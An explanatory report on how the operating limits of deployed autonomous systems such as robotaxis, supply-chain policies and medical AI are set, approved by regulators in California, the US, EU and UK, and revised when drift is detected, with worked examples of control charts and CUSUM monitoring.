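# Who sets the operating limits of deployed autonomous AI, and how they are revised when the system or the world changes

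## What is a validated operating envelope, and why does it go out of date?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the most visible example; other systems reorder warehouse stock or do office tasks on a computer. Before such a system enters service, its maker, its owner or a public authority decides in what conditions it may act and what it may do in them. These limits are its operating envelope. Tests of one version of the system, under the conditions at the time, justify the limits. The software and the world later change, so someone has to notice when the limits no longer fit, and someone needs the power to revise them.

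Waymo's driverless taxis in California have a written operating envelope. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, and Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (August 2026) describes what the department approved. Inside a mapped area, the cars may drive on freeways, city streets and rural roads, at any speed limit and any hour, in rain or fog. They may not drive without a human at the wheel when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The driving industry calls such a description the operational design domain, or ODD.

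Envelopes vary a lot between systems. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) records that in March 2025 Nuro's delivery vehicles could drive at 25 to 35 mph in nothing worse than light rain and moderate fog. Mercedes-Benz's vehicles could drive at 40 mph on certain freeways and highways during the day, but not on flooded highways or in heavy fog. A regulator can also suddenly narrow an envelope. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

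### Conditions and actions

The legal definition of an operational design domain (ODD) in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. It does not specify what the car may do in those conditions. A full envelope therefore needs both a set C of permitted conditions and, for each condition c in C, a set A(c) of admissible actions. The system is inside its envelope while the present condition belongs to C and the action it takes belongs to A(c).

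An incident on a flooded road in April 2026 shows why the second set matters. An unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a stretch of water too deep to cross. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The fault was in how the software responded to such water, since on faster roads it might slow down without stopping.

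An engineer can fix a fault like this by preventing the action (no driving into deep water) or by avoiding the conditions for it (no driving where deep water is likely). Waymo restricted the conditions first. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to withdraw its cars from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Narrowing the conditions is quick because it doesn't require changing the driving software, but it also takes cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

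A list of permitted actions also needs to state the conditions under which each action is allowed. Driving at 25 mph is prudent on a residential street but dangerous in the middle lane of a freeway.

The same two sets apply to systems that don't operate on roads. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) approach autonomy from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and describe it along six dimensions. Two concern what a system may do: its action scope, and its commitment authority, meaning which decisions it may make binding by itself. An ordering program, for example, might be allowed to draft any purchase but commit the firm only to small ones. The other four dimensions are how fast the system acts, how people can override it, how strongly one action constrains later ones, and how tight its guardrails are.

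When a system leaves its envelope or loses confidence, it switches to a more cautious behaviour called a fallback mode. A driverless car's fallback usually ends in a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* goes further and requires the manufacturer to certify that it has designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. Both safeguards depend on someone having excluded the dangerous condition beforehand and on the car recognising it. Mercedes-Benz's approved description explicitly excluded flooded highways, while the weather entry in Waymo's excludes only snow and ice.

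### What the evidence covers

An operating envelope is validated when evidence supports the claim that the system performs acceptably inside it. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a conference of automotive engineers, distinguishes validation from verification. Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, while validation checks whether the system suits its intended use in the real world. For example, a car that slows down for standing water, as its specification requires, passes verification, but it fails validation if it still ends up floating.

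Before applying to deploy an ordinary autonomous car in California, a manufacturer must test it for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads, and the California DMV requires those miles to be driven throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD). The distribution of those miles matters as well as the total. If one mile in a thousand passes through dense fog, 50,000 miles of testing provide only 50 miles of road evidence about fog, and miles driven in dry suburbs don't add to it.

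Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable to new places, but reports that it completes a validation process before it starts driverless service in any new area.

Testing can't cover everything because, as Li and colleagues concede, nobody can list in advance every scenario a machine will meet on an open road. Developers therefore combine evidence from sources such as simulation, real operation and monitoring while the system runs, along with clearly drawn limits. They bring these together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The California DMV requires the description of a safety case to address, among other things, how the company will use the cars, their ODD, the testing, the remote staff who assist them and the response to incidents. The part on testing may explain how the manufacturer looks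 for both known unsafe scenarios and unknown ones, which are dangers that nobody has yet identified.

Every such argument depends on assumptions. A claim that a car gives way to ambulances may rest on several hundred trials with sirens, which support the claim only if sirens still sound much as they did then. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, recommends a written record that links each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence holds. An engineer who learns that sirens have changed could then find the claims that need to be rechecked.

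### How an envelope goes out of date

A little notation makes clear what can change. Let x stand for a situation, y for the right response to it and f(x) for what the system does. Let L measure the harm when the response and the right answer differ. A test programme is in effect an estimate of the average harm

R = Σ P(x) · P(y | x) · L(f(x), y),

summed over all situations and responses. P(x) is how often each situation occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each response is to be the right one in that situation. Drift is a change after approval in P(x), in P(y | x) or in f that weakens the evidence for the old estimate.

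A system's inputs can change even when its software and the rules of the road stay the same. CBS News reports that Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. It doesn't give the cause, but an outage changes what the cars encounter. A test programme may well include the rare case of one dark traffic signal. A large outage can darken signals across whole districts at once, so that a situation with a tiny probability P(x) becomes the usual one. A hospital that buys a new scanner similarly changes the inputs to its diagnostic software. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for advice on detecting such changes in medical devices.

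The right answer can also change while the input stays the same. On 7 February 2025, Ireland lowered the default speed limit on rural local roads from 80 to 60 km/h. It also changed the meaning of an existing sign, a white circle with five diagonal black lines, from 80 to 60 km/h. Some single-lane rural roads carry this sign instead of a number, according to the Government of Ireland's *Speed limits on rural local roads change from 80km/h to 60km/h*. A car that had learned the sign from older photographs would still recognise it but could drive 20 km/h too fast. A monitor that checked only the camera images would detect nothing unusual, because the sign looks the same as before.

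An envelope can also go out of date because the system itself changes, so that the old tests no longer describe the version on the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes how Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses in the autumn of 2025 moved off again while the buses' red lights were still flashing. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. The software then sometimes wrongly classed a waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and the older feature moved the car out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing that feature alone before August could not have revealed the fault.

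Evidence can also expire without any visible failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical machines, lists a recalibrated sensor, a new payload, a different cloud service and a new group of users among the changes that matter. The original claim can lapse after any of these changes, even if no accident follows. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this "evidence decay". The meaning of a tool's interface may change without notice, or an agent's stored memory may fill with outdated assumptions. The agent can still pass its release-day tests, because those tests are out of date too.

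Drift may make a safety monitor unreliable even while the system's behaviour remains safe. Suppose a car hands control to its fallback whenever its confidence falls below 0.9, and engineers chose that figure because at 0.9 the car was right nine times in ten. After a shift in the data, the car might be right only eight times in ten at the same score. Even without a crash, the threshold no longer provides the margin its designers counted on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this loss of calibration as a separate problem.

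A system that keeps learning in service may adapt to changes in the world, but that does not mean it is still safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, does not treat successful adaptation as evidence that the updated system is safe. The better the system fits current inputs, the further it may have moved from the version that was tested. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a "living" safety case, which includes comparisons between new and old versions and dated evidence that developers can trace to particular versions. This is a form of re-validation, which means gathering and judging new evidence to confirm, narrow or widen the envelope.

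### From signal to authority

The system usually keeps running while new evidence is collected. Dai and colleagues propose a loop with four parts for this period. The signal is something measurable, such as the remaining distance to a safety limit or the rate of near misses. The trigger is the value of the signal at which someone or something must respond, and the action is that response, fixed in advance. The authority is whoever has the right to order or approve the action. An authority with the right to restrict, stop or restart a system in service is an escalation authority.

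The system's response becomes more restrictive as the problem gets worse. If a signal breaches a hard threshold, the set of admissible actions, A(c), shrinks while the system keeps running. If the breach persists, the system switches from its usual decision method to a conservative policy. If a high-risk state is sustained, it may commit to no further action without human authorisation. A log records the state, trigger, action and reason each time. A low threshold produces false alarms and a queue of cases for human reviewers, while a high one lets real problems continue longer before anyone acts.

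The worked example is a small supply chain in which a plant ships goods to a distribution centre. In each period, an automated policy decides how much to produce and ship. It cannot produce more than the plant's capacity or ship more than the goods on hand. At the centre, stock minus unfilled orders rises as goods arrive and falls as customers order. Demand, delivery times and capacity are all uncertain, so a generative model produces plausible histories of the three.

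The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost in the worst case:

min over policies, max over distributions near P₀, of E[ Σ (c · production + h₁ · plant stock + h₂ · centre stock + p · unfilled orders) ].

P₀ is the distribution of histories assumed to be normal, c, h₁, h₂ and p are unit costs, and the sum runs over all periods. A further constraint can cap the worst-case chance of running out of stock. The model specifies both parts of the operating envelope exactly. The permitted conditions are the distributions close enough to P₀ for the planner to have tested the policy against them, and the limits on production and shipment define the admissible actions. If demand moves outside that set of distributions, the calculated worst case is no longer a valid bound.

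While the policy is in use, software monitors for missed service targets, a plant that repeatedly hits its capacity, sudden jumps in delivery time and signs of the bullwhip effect, in which small swings in customer demand grow into large swings in the orders sent up the supply chain. The bullwhip effect can be measured by dividing the variance of orders by the variance of demand. When any of these signals crosses its threshold, a base-stock rule replaces the automated policy. This rule orders enough to bring stock plus goods on order, minus unfilled orders, up to a single target level. If the target is 500 units and the current total is 430, the rule orders 70.

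The simple rule is easy to inspect, and with a fixed target it also adds no amplification of its own. Each order equals whatever customers took since the last one, so orders vary exactly as much as demand does and the ratio returns to one. The rule's weak point is its target, which somebody calculated from an earlier estimate of demand.

If the breaches persist, a human must authorise further commitments under a "pre-specified authority matrix", a table of who may approve what. The example has two steps instead of the general loop's three because the first breach leads straight to the conservative policy. Dai and colleagues give no figures for "persistent" or "sustained". They describe the article as "conceptual and design-oriented" and report no trial of the loop in a working business.

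Dai and colleagues insist that every escalation needs a clearly assigned owner, but they don't say who should hold each power in the authority matrix. Management can assign these powers inside one company, but on a public road the manufacturer, the operator and more than one regulator each have a claim to some of them.

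## Who decides where and how an autonomous system may operate?

Almost everywhere, the company that builds an autonomous system proposes its operating limits. Laws differ on who must approve those limits before the system enters service and how much the approver can check.

| Law | Who proposes the limits | Who judges the evidence | Who only receives notice | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
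| California road permits | Manufacturer | Department of Motor Vehicles, before service | Cities and counties | Safety case, test data and crash reports, mostly from the manufacturer |
| US federal vehicle law | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; the regulator acts on defects afterwards | Federal regulator, through crash reports | Equipment standards, crashes and defects |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | Provider | Provider | Deployer, through the instructions for use | Technical file, which authorities can demand later |
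| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Company seeking authorisation | Transport secretary, before service | Varies; local licensing bodies must consent to taxi-like services | Evidence measured against published safety principles |

### Approval before service in California

California's DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer still specifies the operational design domain (ODD) and certifies that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside that domain. The manufacturer also lists the common conditions, such as bad weather or certain road features, in which the vehicle cannot drive reliably. It submits a description of its safety case and certifies that it has concluded from its own tests that the vehicles are safe. The person who completes these plans and reports signs them under penalty of perjury.

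The department must approve a complete application if the manufacturer's testing satisfies it that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The law firm Covington points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the department a good deal of discretion.

The missing definition matters most when a car drives well on average but badly in one condition. A car's overall crash rate is the average of its rates in each condition, weighted by the share of miles driven there. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driverless car has 0.4 crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic and 8 in construction zones, which make up 1% of its miles. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 8, or about 0.48. Human drivers with rates of 1 and 2 in the same conditions would average 1.01. The car then crashes about half as often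 as people overall but four times as often in construction zones. An official who compared the overall rates would approve the whole envelope, while one who compared each condition would exclude construction zones. The California test allows either approach. It also doesn't settle whether a human driver is the right comparison.

The department judges applications mainly from documents. For a driverless car, the application includes the miles driven, the crash reports sent to the federal regulator, and a year's records of hard braking and of vehicles that became stuck. The safety case must cover the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation, among other things. Officials can ask for more information and consult outside experts, but the standard for approval refers to the manufacturer's own testing, and the rules don't require the department to run any tests itself. The $3,275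 application fee would cover little of an outside engineer's time.

According to Covington, some companies commenting on this review argued that the department was asking for more than the industry's own standard includes in its definition of a safety case, and others worried about showing confidential material to third parties. The department rejected the first objection and answered the second by promising confidentiality terms in its contracts with the experts.

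Cities and counties have no part in the decision, but the manufacturer must certify that it has sent them a written notice with the ODD, a list of the public roads the vehicles will use, the start date, the days and hours of operation, and a contact person. Local emergency officials have gained the power to order driverless vehicles out of an emergency zone temporarily, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

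### A second approval for carrying passengers

A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides in California also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates hired passenger transport. Commission staff check the company's Passenger Safety Plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and reach a human during the ride, and what happens if a hostile person approaches. They don't judge the driving, which is the DMV's responsibility. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) applied this division to Waymo's latest expansion, where staff could decide only whether the updated plan met the commission's existing requirements.

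San Diego's public transit agency had protested the expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless taxis operate on their streets. Waymo replied that the commission had already considered and rejected local control, because a municipal veto would create a patchwork of local rules. Huneycutt found that the protest raised policy questions outside the staff's authority and pointed the transit agency to a separate rulemaking.

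The commission's staff had nonetheless asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and its communications with riders. That exchange covered Waymo's own passengers, while the transit agency was worried about people on a bus stuck behind the car. No official in this process had to weigh the bus passengers' interests separately. The DMV's "unreasonable risk" test concerns accidents and injuries, and a blocked trolley line may not cause either.

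Airports, by contrast, have a veto, because a company needs an airport's consent before it offers driverless rides there under the commission's deployment programme. In *Track 1A Decision*, Commissioner Baker (2026) proposed keeping that requirement and allowing airport service under the commission's driverless pilot programme on similar terms. Local consent is therefore workable in at least one setting. But an airport controls a small and clearly bounded set of roads, while a city's refusal could cut a regional service in two.

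Baker's proposal of 4 September 2026, which needed a commission vote on 8 October or later to take legal effect, would also make more ODDs public. At the time, the commission published them only for full driverless service. Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla argued that the DMV already holds the information, and Tesla added that an ODD can contain trade secrets. Several cities and transport agencies wanted ODDs posted publicly, and San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted advance notice of changes. Baker mostly sided with the cities on publication. Companies would disclose the map, hours, road types, weather and speed range, but not the engineering behind them. Updates would be due within one business day after the DMV approved a change, so cities would still learn of an expanded ODD only after the decision.

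### Self-certification under US federal law

Under federal law, by contrast, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and may then sell it without the government's approval. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects afterwards and require a recall. No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA has for years invited manufacturers to publish safety self-assessments, but as Covington notes, these are voluntary and the agency does not approve or comment on them.

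No federal official approves the ODD for a driverless car with ordinary controls. States control licensing, registration and traffic law, and California uses that authority to run its permit scheme. In a state without such a scheme, the manufacturer's own limits stand until a defect, a traffic violation or a lawsuit prompts someone else to intervene.

The federal government announced several changes in 2026, but most are plans. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that a national strategy published on 3 September creates no binding duties and leaves the division between federal and state power unchanged. It also reports that NHTSA is preparing an early-stage notice on minimum performance standards for automated driving. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the standards before the current presidential term ends, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous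 Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). The standards would name "behavioral competencies" and set tests for them.

Such standards are hard to write because federal law requires them to be objective. Morrison's aim is for a manufacturer to know with certainty whether its vehicle passes. An objective test might involve driving the car at 30 mph towards a stopped school bus from a set distance and measuring where the car stops. Anyone can repeat the test and get a clear result, but it covers only the situations its designers thought of. A safety case can cover a much wider range of situations, but someone has to judge whether its argument is good. In Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), the policy analyst Marc Scribner favours safety cases for now, because there is no agreement yet on the right performance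 standard or how to test it.

NHTSA took a more direct role with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In July 2026 it exempted Zoox from eight equipment standards so that the company could charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels or pedals. Zoox may put up to 2,500 of these vehicles on the road each year (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). The US Department of Transportation attached a condition under which NHTSA issues "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes this as a set of operating conditions that the agency can update, rather than a single finding that the vehicle complies.

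Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicles have no steering wheel and didn't meet federal equipment standards. NHTSA could attach conditions to the exemption, which comes close to federal approval of an operating envelope. A competitor that put equally capable software into a car with a steering wheel would need no exemption and would face no such conditions. The strength of federal review therefore depends on the cabin's equipment, which is a poor guide to how risky the driving is. NHTSA also plans to rewrite several of the equipment standards and expects that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. In that case, it would lose its power to set such conditions unless the agency or Congress creates a replacement.

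Congress has considered a national framework for driverless trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act, which the House transportation committee advanced by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* reports the vote, but its headline wrongly attributes it to the whole House. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. Each manufacturer would then certify its own trucks through a safety case showing that they are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the safety case would have to cover the ODD, an analysis of hazards and a list of competencies such as recognising school buses. The safety case is also the main document in California's system, but under the bill the manufacturer would judge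 it.

Another bill would reduce what states can decide. The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced in February 2026, would bar states and cities from prohibiting the manufacture or sale of automated driving systems "in whole or in part", as FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* reports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also asked for a voluntary federal pilot programme that would override state law. Holland & Knight (2026) quote his letter, which paired this request with mandatory safety management systems, a company's internal procedures for finding and controlling hazards. If Congress overrode the states before NHTSA had its driving standards in place, there could for a time be nobody outside the company assessing a system's operating limits before it entered service.

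### Provider and deployer in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems in general, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. It divides responsibility between the provider, which builds and supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider states the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The legal definition of intended purpose includes what the provider says in sales material as well as in the instructions, so a provider can't promise broad uses in a brochure and then rely on narrow limits in the manual.

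The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If a provider tested a hiring tool on English-language applications for office jobs, an employer that uses it on Polish-language applications for warehouse work has gone beyond what the tests support. A deployer can also legally become the provider, for example by giving a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. It must then produce the evidence for the new use itself.

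For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Independent assessors mainly assess some biometric systems and products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside assessment under other EU law. National authorities can demand the provider's technical documentation, but usually see it only after the system is on the market. The deployer may know the local conditions far better than the provider does. A hospital, for instance, knows its patients but seldom has the test data to tell whether the stated limits suit them.

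The Act as passed applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Driverless cars fall largely outside this part of the Act. EU vehicle law requires a national authority to approve each type of vehicle before sale, whereas providers of hiring software mostly assess it themselves.

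### Britain and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. The authorisation identifies the automated features and the places and circumstances in which they may operate. Unlike California, Britain has a safety benchmark in the statute, which requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter comparison than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The benchmark leaves open whether a car must match a careful driver in every condition or only overall.

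Local bodies have more power in Britain than in California. A company that wants a British permit for a driverless taxi-like service needs the consent of the area's taxi licensing authorities. San Diego's transit agency, which regulates taxis, was asking for roughly this power. In June 2025 the British government said it would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

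The United Nations' vehicle-rules forum in Geneva writes technical regulations under two treaties but does not authorise vehicles itself. Under a 1958 agreement, governments approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. A 1998 agreement produces global technical regulations that countries can also use with self-certification, as the United States does. Fischer reports that NHTSA is helping to shape a 2026 global technical regulation on automated driving, and that the US strategy seeks recognition abroad for self-certification. A shared regulation would let a manufacturer prepare much of its evidence once for many countries, but national and local law would still determine whether the car may use a particular street in Manchester or Munich.

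### Should developers set their own limits?

The developer's best argument for setting the limits itself is that it knows the system best. Its engineers have the driving logs and simulations and know which situations the software handles badly, while a regulator sees a selection prepared by the company. California's record gives this argument some support. The DMV approved a flood exclusion for Mercedes-Benz, but Waymo's weather entry has none. Waymo may have shown the department that its cars could cope with floods, but the difference suggests that the DMV starts from each manufacturer's list of dangers rather than its own.

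Supporters of outside approval can reply that a company's knowledge is only useful to the public if someone makes the company write it down. Writing a safety case forces engineers to state which dangers they considered and what evidence they have for each, and an outside expert who has read several companies' cases can ask why one of them left out floods. This reply assumes that the regulator has enough staff to read the cases closely. If it doesn't, its approval can make a company's own judgement look independently checked when it wasn't.

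Developers also argue that they can change limits faster than regulators can. Waymo withdrew its cars from flood-prone roads on the day of the April 2026 incident, faster than any permit process would have allowed. Approval can be slow. The DMV approved Waymo's larger California area on 21 November 2025, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports, but the Public Utilities Commission did not approve it until 14 August 2026. However, Waymo took more than two months of that time to file its request, and the commission had approved the previous expansion within eight weeks of filing. Delay also affects people outside the company. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups representing blind people were among those who wrote to the commission in support of Waymo's expansion.

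The speed argument is much stronger for narrowing a system's operating limits than for widening them. A company that discovers a danger should be free to withdraw at once, and California's rules let it leave an area without asking permission. The need for approval mainly delays expansion to new areas, new kinds of road and higher speeds, where there is the least evidence.

The argument for outside approval is that a company may not pay for all the harm its system causes. Suppose that letting the system drive on freeways would earn the company $10 million a year and cause $15 million of expected harm, of which the company would end up paying half. The company would gain $2.5 million, while society as a whole, including the company, would lose $5 million. In general, a company that pays a share s of the harm has a financial reason to widen the operating limits whenever the added profit exceeds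 s times the added harm. Fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation raise s, but they come after people have been hurt, and a young company may run out of money before it has paid.

A developer could answer that the sum leaves out the crashes its cars prevent. If human drivers would have caused $20 million of harm on the same trips, the driverless cars reduce total harm by $5 million. The company can't charge the people who were never hit, so it might even expand too slowly. This is a good reply where the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. But there has to be evidence that they are safer on freeways, at night or around construction crews, and the company presenting that evidence is the one that wants to expand.

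Another reason for an outside judge is that not everyone exposed to the risk has consented to it. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi and can accept its terms, but a cyclist beside it or a road worker in a closed lane has made no such choice. Developers can fairly reply that nobody asks the cyclist about each newly licensed teenager either, but the state has an independent examiner test those teenagers on behalf of everyone else on the road. One software fault can affect thousands of cars at once, which is a reason to examine the software at least as carefully.

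Companies sometimes restrict their own systems without an order. Claims Journal reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The DMV nevertheless barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, according to CBS News. Waymo could act first because it had the data, but it could also decide when to end its voluntary pause, whereas the DMV's order requires it to satisfy someone outside the company before its driverless cars return.

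The developer is therefore best placed to propose the operating limits and should be able to tighten them without permission. Someone who doesn't profit from the service should decide whether to loosen them, at least where bystanders bear much of the risk. California and Britain come closest to this arrangement for cars. The weakness in California is that the regulator depends on the applicant for nearly all of the evidence.

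## How does anyone notice that a system has drifted?

To notice drift, someone has to measure the running system and compare the results with those from when it was approved. The table lists five things an operator can measure for a driverless car and for a hospital program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Signal | Sepsis program | Driverless car | When it arrives | Main weakness |
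|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing or late blood tests | Share of miles in fog | At once | Many changes are harmless |
| Outputs | Share of patients who trigger an alert | How often the car stops | At once | Sicker patients should trigger more alerts |
| Human overrides | Doctors dismiss alerts | Test drivers take the wheel | Minutes to days | People override for many reasons |
| Near misses | Staff catch a wrong dose in time | Hard braking | Minutes to days | Somebody must define them |
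| Outcomes | Whether the patient had sepsis | Injuries | Days to years | Late, rare or missing |

Inputs are the easiest to watch because the data are already arriving. A shift in them is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, monitored the inputs of a program that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023 it detected a shift in the results of one blood test. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) indicates that this test had too little weight to matter much, though the same shift in a more important input could have changed the predictions.

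Overrides are more direct evidence of whether the system is right, since a person has looked at its answer and disagreed. But people also ignore good advice when they get too much of it. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of a widely used sepsis program's alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this to fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures.

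### Why outcomes arrive late or never

Outcomes are the best signal of drift because they show whether the system was right, but they take time. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The outcome for a program that predicted transfers to intensive care was usually known within one to three days. A sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days to reach the records, and a confirmed diagnosis in an outpatient clinic took two to eight weeks. A fault could therefore affect patients for weeks before the first outcome revealed it.

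A system's warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how doctors who act on a prediction change the record that engineers later use to judge it. Suppose a program warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics save 40 of them. The records then show 20 correct warnings and 80 false ones. If the doctors get better at treating sepsis, more warnings will be recorded as false, and the program will appear less accurate even if its predictions haven't changed.

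Greater autonomy can also remove the person who would have noticed the mistake. When software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, there is no radiologist's reading to compare with its own. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random sample of these films. This takes time, and checking only a sample delays detection. If radiologists re-read one film in twenty, a test that needs 500 checked films can't be run until the software has reported 10,000.

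### Control charts

Whatever the signal, someone has to decide when a change is too large to be chance. The traditional tool is a control chart, which factories have used for about a century. It plots a measurement week by week between two limits. For a proportion such as the override rate, with a normal rate p₀ and n cases a week, the limits are

p₀ ± 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. With a normal override rate of 2% and 500 cases a week, the standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 3.9%. The lower limit is about 0.1%, so only a week with no overrides falls below it.

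The chart will signal in about half of all weeks if the true rate doubles to 4%, but in only roughly one week in eight if it rises to 3%, because the chart tests each week separately. Six weeks in a row at 3% would make most people suspicious, but none of those weeks would cross the limit.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence. The user chooses a normal rate p₀ and a worse rate p₁ that the test should detect. After each case t, the score S changes according to

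S₀ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ),

where wₜ = ln(p₁/p₀) if someone overrode the system, and wₜ = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if nobody did. An alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. Each weight measures how much better the worse rate explains that case than the normal rate does.

If the normal override rate is 2% and the worse rate is 4%, an override is twice as likely at the worse rate, so each one adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the score. Every other case adds ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206, so about 34 cases without an override cancel one override. Six overrides in a row would raise the score from zero to 4.16 and set off an alarm at a threshold of 4.

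Once the true rate is 4%, the score rises on average by

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079 per case.

Dividing the threshold of 4 by 0.0079 gives a delay of roughly 500 cases. This estimate is somewhat high because the floor at zero discards some of the falls. A fuller calculation gives a little over 400. A clinic with 50 cases a day would wait eight to ten days.

The floor prevents a good record from hiding a new problem. At the normal rate of 2%, the score falls by an average of 0.0063 per case. Without the floor, it would be about −32 after 5,000 normal cases, and it would then take about 4,000 cases at the worse rate just to bring the score back to zero.

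By the same arithmetic, serious crashes are too rare to give a timely alarm for driverless cars. In the example, the alarm comes after about 20 overrides. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports Waymo's own figures for Phoenix, which are 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.10 for human drivers. If Waymo's rate doubled, a CUSUM test with the same threshold would need about 20 such crashes, which would take about a billion miles. Waymo had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix by the end of 2025. An operator can't wait for that many injuries, so it has to watch more frequent events such as hard braking, even though they are a weaker measure of harm.

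### Who should choose the alarm threshold?

A lower threshold catches drift sooner but causes more false alarms. For the example above, the approximate figures are:

| Threshold | Cases before a real doubling is detected | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 380 | 3,300 |
| 4 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 630 | 28,000 |

Raising the threshold by one point adds about 126 cases to the delay and roughly triples the time between false alarms. The engineers who investigate false alarms often benefit from a higher threshold while patients or other road users bear the harm from the delay, so the drop in false alarms is a weaker reason to raise it than it seems.

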